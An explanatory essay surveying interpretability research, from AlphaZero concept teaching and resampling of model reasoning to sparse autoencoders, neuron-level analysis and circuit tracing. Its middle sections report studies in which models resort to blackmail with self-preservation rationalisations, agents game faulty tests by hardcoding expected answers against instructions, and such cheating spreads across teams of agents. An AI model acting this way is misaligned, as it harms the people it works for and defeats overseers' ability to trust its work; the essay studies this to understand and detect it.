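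This produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving each concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games explained them too well.

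They then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

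In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That pawn move exposes Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

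Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a player who found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar puzzle afterwards. The player was unwilling to remain behind in material in return for space, as AlphaZero had done.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The filters also kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn.

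It is also an unusual kind of explanation, because the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as chess students often do, without being given a description. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Learning from examples works if the student is already among the best in the world, but it would be much less useful to an official who has to decide whether to approve a superhuman system's plan.

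### Open-ended answers and changing prompts

The CoinRun agent has nine actions and a chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, so a researcher can ask why the system chose one over another. A language model has no such list of possible paragraphs, so a researcher who asks why it wrote a particular one first has to specify the alternatives.

Researchers therefore define their own categories of replies. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario in which the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Another language model sorted the replies into six categories, including explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing and acceptance. The resulting explanations describe what moves a reply from one category to another, so different categories could have led to a different explanation of the same reply.

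The prompt can also change how a model does a task, even though the model's weights stay the same. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on reasoning problems whose premises contradict what the models learned in training. The most influential sentences in the models' reasoning were those containing recalled facts or expressions of uncertainty. When the prompt asked the models to acknowledge the false premises first, accuracy rose, and sentences containing plans or calculations became the most influential. An explanation of how a model solves such problems may therefore apply to only one way of prompting it.

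### Reasoning over thousands of forward passes

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different reasoning and a different answer each time.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team thinks its field has neglected long reasoning. Most of the field's methods are for studying a single forward pass, but most of the interesting behaviour of frontier models involves long reasoning. In principle, researchers could study only the few forward passes that matter, but the team considers it an open problem how to do so without losing something important.

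Gradients can't pass through the random choice of tokens, so a method that uses them to trace influence backwards has to stop there. A mechanism may also run partly through the text. For example, one forward pass may make the token "wait" likely, and if that token is chosen, later passes respond to it. Both steps are hard to describe as parts of one mechanism inside the network. The team still thinks the problem is "highly tractable", and two of the studies it supervised make use of the randomness.

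Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each sentence of the reasoning affects the final answer:

1. Keep everything the model wrote before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place, and record its answers.
3. Have it continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new one there.
4. Leave out the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
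5. Compare the two sets of answers.

In symbols,

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

A is the answer with sentence Sᵢ in place, A′ is the answer without it, and Tᵢ is a replacement that differs in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, and the model gets it right 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

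In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, giving 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 of its reasoning, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it switched to converting the number to decimal first. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and eventually traced its mistake to the leading zero.

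An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, did not detect the importance of sentence 13. That sentence only started a new calculation, so forcing an answer at that point did not yet produce a better one.

Bogdan and colleagues applied their method to 20 solutions to ten maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences in which the network planned or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences in which it calculated. Two other measures, which use the network's attention, had only modest average rank correlations with this one, of about 0.2.

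A model can undo the experiment by writing the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays away, and count how many attempts this takes. In the blackmail scenario, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the models' decisions barely changed without them, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

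Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival were mostly rationalisations. That seems right, but self-preservation may still have played a role, because deleting a sentence does not remove the tendency in the weights that produced it. Another of their experiments shows that something can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer portions of this reasoning under the same question without the hint. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, so in cases like this there may be no single decisive sentence.

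The results also cast doubt on the simpler method of editing the reasoning by hand to see what happens. Handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail had little effect on how often it occurred. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tried only the handwritten sentences could wrongly conclude that doubts or ethical objections don't affect the model's behavior.

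Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A solution of 144 sentences requires more than 14,000 continuations. An agent that writes thirty million tokens in a week produces about a million sentences of similar length, so the same procedure would require about a hundred million continuations, many of which would run for days.

### Tools, memory and other agents

An agent's actions make resampling harder still. A researcher can rerun a maths solution repeatedly, but to rerun a day of an agent's work they would have to restore every file, web page and inbox to its state at the start of that day. The cause of an action may also be outside the network, in a search result or in a note the agent wrote the day before.

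Other agents can also be part of the cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

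When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model weights were the same in all these cases.

Some agents then received a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier conversation, and inspecting the weights or the notes would have missed it.

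Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and did not label any work "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first measurement, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where the honest agents warned others about the faulty test.

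Vaid's experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence of copying than the gap between 44% and 2%, which could also arise if neighbours cheated for a shared reason. The effect is not universal. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem the networks worked on, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also probed the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for signs of being told that cheating is allowed. The scale was set so that working alone scored 0 and being told that cheating was allowed scored 1. The model scored 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, but both scores are well above zero. Interpretability can therefore help explain why a single agent copies a cheat.

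Even a full account of the model would not be enough to explain how a team of agents behaves. It would include the model's tendency to copy cheats, but not who sees whose work or in what order. The order matters a lot. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

### Kästner and Crook on the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue that research on explainable AI cannot show how a system works as a whole because it follows a "divide and conquer" strategy. Researchers develop many methods, identify situations in which people need explanations, and match the two. For example, LIME can help someone choose between two classifiers. Each explanation may be correct, but Kästner and Crook argue that no number of them will reveal how the parts of a network work together, and they think safety requires knowing this.

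One proposal is to study a network as biologists study an organism. Researchers would divide its behaviour into functions, find the parts that perform them, interfere with those parts, and check that the parts together produce the behaviour. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detection in an image classifier and rebuilt the mechanism by hand.

Kästner and Crook anticipate and answer several objections. A model may have 175 billion parameters, but they expect patterns to recur, so nobody has to examine each parameter. People may lack the right concepts, but scientists regularly invent new ones. Neuroscientists still don't understand the brain, but researchers can record everything in a network and run any experiment they like on it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. The work is expensive, but findings about one model may carry over to others.

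The CoinRun study supports them. Attribution alone would have produced a series of coloured pictures, but Hilton and colleagues combined it with other methods to form a hypothesis about the network, which they then tested by editing the weights. This also fits Kästner and Crook's view that the two approaches complement each other.

AlphaZero gives mixed support to the hope that findings will carry over. In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. But after the same opening moves, one run gave a 92.8% probability to one reply, while another gave 89.2% to a different reply. A general account of how AlphaZero represents chess might apply to both networks, but an explanation of how one of them plays this opening would not.

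Long reasoning fits their picture less well, because part of the organisation they want to uncover is in the text. Bogdan and colleagues identified sentence 13 by running the model repeatedly, without examining the network's internals. Researchers would still have to examine them to learn how the network came to write that sentence.

Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic interpretability will not precisely predict how models behave in social settings, though they expect it to do better than piecemeal methods. They argue that explaining single outputs does not explain a network, and Vaid's experiments suggest that explaining single networks does not explain a team of agents either. But Vaid's main method for learning how cheating spreads was to change what agents could see and count how many cheated, which did not require explaining the network's parts.

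For a single network, their strategy depends on finding parts that people can recognise. Even in the small CoinRun network, Hilton and colleagues easily found such parts in only one of the five layers.

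## Whether large networks have readable parts

An explanation of how a network works has to name parts, and it is useful only if each part means the same thing for every input. Suppose an engineer at the bank finds a neuron in the loan classifier that responds to missed payments and is active for many rejected applicants. If the same neuron also responds to applicants who live near the coast, the engineer can't tell from its activity why the classifier rejected a particular person. Switching the neuron off would also change decisions unrelated to missed payments.

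Neurons are the obvious parts to study first, because the network already computes with them. But for years most researchers thought too few neurons had a single meaning, and many built substitutes for them to study instead. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped convince them of this argued that they had misread the evidence.

### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues described a neuron in this network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata calls this one the most famous example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy for researchers to interpret.

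Neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

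### Superposition

Training may produce neurons like these because the network has more features to represent than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores the extra features by overlapping them.

A layer with only two neurons can represent five features by giving each its own direction. The neurons' outputs are coordinates on a plane, and if they can be negative, the five directions can be evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart.

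| Feature | Angle | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two outputs by that feature's coordinates and adds the results. If only A is active, the check for A gives 1. The checks for its neighbours B and E give 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although neither is active. The checks for C and D give −0.81. The later layer can remove all these errors by subtracting 0.31 from each result and replacing negative numbers with zero. This leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the others, and the layer can then scale the 0.69 to 1.

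This fails if A and C are active together. Their coordinates add up to 0.19 and 0.59, so the checks for A and C each give only 0.19, while the check for B, which lies between them, gives 0.62. After the subtraction, the later layer misses A and C and detects B, even though B is not active.

Such collisions matter little if features are rarely active. If each of the five features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand. If each is active half the time, that happens in 81% of inputs. Most features of text are rare (few passages contain Hebrew or a DNA sequence, for example), so a network could gain a lot of capacity while making only occasional mistakes. Real layers also have thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions has room for far more directions than neurons, with overlaps much smaller than 0.31.

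The neurons in the example are polysemantic. Neuron 1 is most active for A but is also active for B and E, so a researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find three unrelated things.

However, finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise. In one, the features don't overlap, but their directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features at right angles to each other could both lie at 45 degrees to the directions of two neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

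If superposition is why a single neuron responds to several features, neurons would be nearly useless as parts of an explanation. As Cammarata describes the idea, the network could have combined features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers would learn almost nothing from knowing which ones share a neuron. They would have to separate the features before they could study anything else.

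### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to do this separating. It converts the first network's activations, x, into a long list of feature strengths, f, most of which should be zero. Then it tries to rebuild the activations from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec holds the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

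In the two-neuron example, suppose the SAE has learned all five directions and receives the activations (0.31, 0.95). It can rebuild them using either B at strength 1 or A and C at strength 1.62 each. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is λ for B alone and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours the simpler and correct answer.

The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too weak. With λ at 0.2, the SAE's loss is lowest when B is 0.9 rather than 1.

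*Towards Monosemanticity* used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which separately represented DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and many other things. An evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much more interpretable.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in several languages. When the researchers set that feature to a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. To check whether the method had merely rediscovered neurons, they compared the features in a million-feature dictionary with the model's neurons. For 82% of those features, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's.

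Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that recent advances had opened up a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

If an SAE captured everything that mattered, researchers could replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and the model would work as before. They usually test this in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best residual stream SAEs usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million dictionary entries, which left the model performing like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Studying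 how features in different layers interact requires several SAEs at once, which could reduce performance further.

Many papers had made the results look better by reporting "loss recovered". A language model's loss measures how far off its predictions are. Suppose it is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE inserted, and 13 with all the activations set to zero. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is severe. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the point about compute but guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

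Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits an SAE's error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activations and a part that can't. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer features that the SAE has not yet learned than the predictable part does, but it still damages the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

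In 2025, a Google DeepMind team tested whether SAEs were useful in practice. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. If SAE features match the model's real concepts, probes that use them should work better on unfamiliar requests. The SAE probes mostly did not generalise better than ordinary probes on the raw activations, and the team gave SAEs a lower priority afterwards.

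*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. It compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had some components fixed at random values instead of learned. On activations from real language models, the partly random SAEs matched the trained ones on all the standard measures. On artificial data with known features, SAEs often failed to recover those features even when they reconstructed the activations well.

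The Golden Gate Bridge feature changed the model's behaviour as expected from its label, so these results don't show that every SAE feature is an illusion. But good scores on the usual measures don't establish whether a dictionary contains the model's own features.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption behind all of this, that a feature is a direction and that moving further along it means more of the same feature. Hewitt found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered well towards one task but steered towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt had trained the vectors to do this, so such directions may be rare among those a model normally uses, but a label that is right at one strength could still be wrong at another.

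### The return to neurons

If the substitutes also have problems, researchers may have given up on neurons too early. A transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks, which alternate with attention blocks. Each neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output of the whole MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. They repeated the comparison with the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that choice, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average values.

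Using individual neurons instead of mixed outputs reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a better way of estimating effects as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference between "is" and "are" almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. This choice is a very small part of what a language model does, but the result removed one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

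Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, went much further in an informal essay in October 2026. He argues that networks are "already clean" and that researchers can study their neurons directly, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 detects a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

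He blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks represented broader categories, so a small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, the smallest networks should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

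Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model can have a strongly positive or strongly negative output, and he counts these as two poles because they can have different meanings.

| Cammarata's description of the pole | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
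| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* but also seemed to respond to unrelated things, because the auditing tool analyzed only the preceding text and the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

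Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic became that way through what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron during training shows how each meaning led to the next.

This is a good argument that the mixture isn't arbitrary, but the finished neuron still has no single meaning. An engineer who sees it fire has to work out whether the text contains "iy" or is about home repairs. If "related" can cover meanings this different, the 90% estimate depends a lot on how loosely the auditor uses the word.

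### The companion paper and the Anthropic study

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), published on 10 November, presents Goodfire's technical results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time by switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations in each forward pass. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they describe as a modest effect. But Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a large amount of training compute.

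Tigges and colleagues then studied what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more effect than the others. Comparing computations this way is more useful than asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, since two very different texts might lead to the same computation. They also found some truly polysemantic neurons, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

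Finally, AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in three ways:

- A language model that had read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.
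- The descriptions were good enough to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative, because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures. Telling relevant passages from random ones is an easier test. The description "American geography" might pass it for the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention any American place.

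In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) separately defend neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an earlier automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention John.

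Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If meanings changed from layer to layer, researchers would need a new dictionary for each layer.

Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A researcher could therefore read the neurons involved in recalling a fact, but would have to read a lot of them.

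### Objections

Critics responded to Cammarata's essay before the technical results came out. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts is not generally dismissive of interpretability, and had written a year earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were "rising fast". Nanda said the new work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

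Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center led the CoinRun study, which Cammarata also worked on. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

In reply, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news is not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

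Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles for which someone can name a main function, while Hilton refers to a model's inner workings, including how millions of neurons affect one another. There is no agreed way to measure how much of those workings people understand, so Hilton's number is best read as "almost none". Potts's description of the essay as a hunch was fair in October, but it fits the November papers less well because they contain experiments that others can repeat.

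inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, soon tried to extend one of them. This reply, posted on 28 November, measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure in Goodfire's experiment. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still went up.

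| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also disputes Goodfire's figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than Goodfire reported.

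Part of the tidiness may also come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code, for example, will look like a code specialist even if it isn't selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of by expert, and the neurons looked almost as selective. That check didn't cover Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

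None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai planned to study separately. Other evidence counts against neurons as the readable parts. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives a separate description for each distinct pattern that activates a neuron. In three open language models, its descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than those from methods that describe a neuron in a single pass. This fits the view that many neurons have several meanings, though the patterns could also turn out to be related, as Cammarata would predict.

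*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary the most. Explanations based on the components were more complete and easier to understand. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata argues in part that newer architectures have made neurons more readable.

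### Superposition between the neurons

Even if a network's neurons are readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, because it has to hold everything that one layer passes to later ones. Superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points out that another method of decomposing MLP blocks found fewer working parts than neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

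If that is right, both sides are partly right. Neurons can be readable even though the overcrowded channel between them makes their connections hard to interpret. In the two-neuron example, a part that checks for B picks up 0.31 whenever A is active. Anyone who calculated the connection between A and that part from the weights would find a sizeable link, even if A were unrelated to B.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such links interference weights, meaning interactions between interpretable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two parts can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together on real text. This problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect set of features. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that many of the links between features went unused across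 millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a single-layer transformer so that they could measure how much each weight affected the output and whether it helped. They also still describe neurons as polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

### What a list of neurons would show

If Cammarata is right, and researchers can describe about 97% of a model's poles, they would have a vocabulary for what the model represents without training a second network that might distort it. They could look up whether a model has neurons for computer viruses, or see which neurons are active when it answers a question about leases.

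Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried some uses of this kind with neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had modified.

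The remaining 3% could still matter a great deal. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not yet understood, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a grammatical choice, so the unexplained poles could easily include those behind a behaviour that someone would want to know about.

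Descriptions also depend on the text researchers use to find them. The Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes is rare, and a smaller sample might have missed it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but compares it with the original reasons for reverse-engineering transformers. These included explaining unexpected behaviour in new situations and anticipating problems in models that don't exist yet. A neuron's description could be accurate on ten billion tokens of ordinary text and still be wrong in situations that text doesn't cover.

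Even a complete and correct list would cover only the MLP blocks. It would leave out attention, which carries information between tokens, and wouldn't show which active neurons influenced which others. An agent that fixes a program honestly and one that cheats on the tests probably use many of the same neurons, such as those for tests, errors and expected results. To tell the two agents apart, researchers would have to trace how those neurons affect one another on the way to the output.

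## Whether the mechanisms of large models can be traced

A circuit is a set of components in a network, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. So far, researchers have mostly traced circuits for behaviours much simpler than cheating on a test, such as choosing a name, a letter or a closing quotation mark as the next token.

### Finding and testing a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, predicts the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary".

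They scored the model by its logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If Mary's logit is higher than John's by d, the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

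Researchers can test what a component contributes by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its output. The simplest way is to set the output to zero, but later components may depend on the output's usual value, so zeroing it can impair the model in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common.

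Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces a component's output with the output from one other chosen input. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the sentence above. Mary's logit is 3.5 higher than John's, so "Mary" is about 33 times as likely.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, and save the activations. The right answer is now "John", and the difference is −3.5.
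3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head with its saved output from step 2, and let the later layers recalculate. The difference falls to 0.7, so "Mary" is only twice as likely.

The patch moved the difference by 2.8 out of a possible 7, or 40% of the way to the other answer. An attention block contains parallel units called attention heads, each of which selects certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a researcher can repeat step 3 for each. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which changes only what a head sends to chosen later components, to distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

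They then proposed three tests for a finished circuit. Let F(M) be the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's when everything else is ablated.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit alone should do the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of the circuit's components. If the same components are removed from both, the circuit and the model should still perform alike.
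- Minimality requires that, for every component v, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each component should matter at least when certain others are missing.

### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

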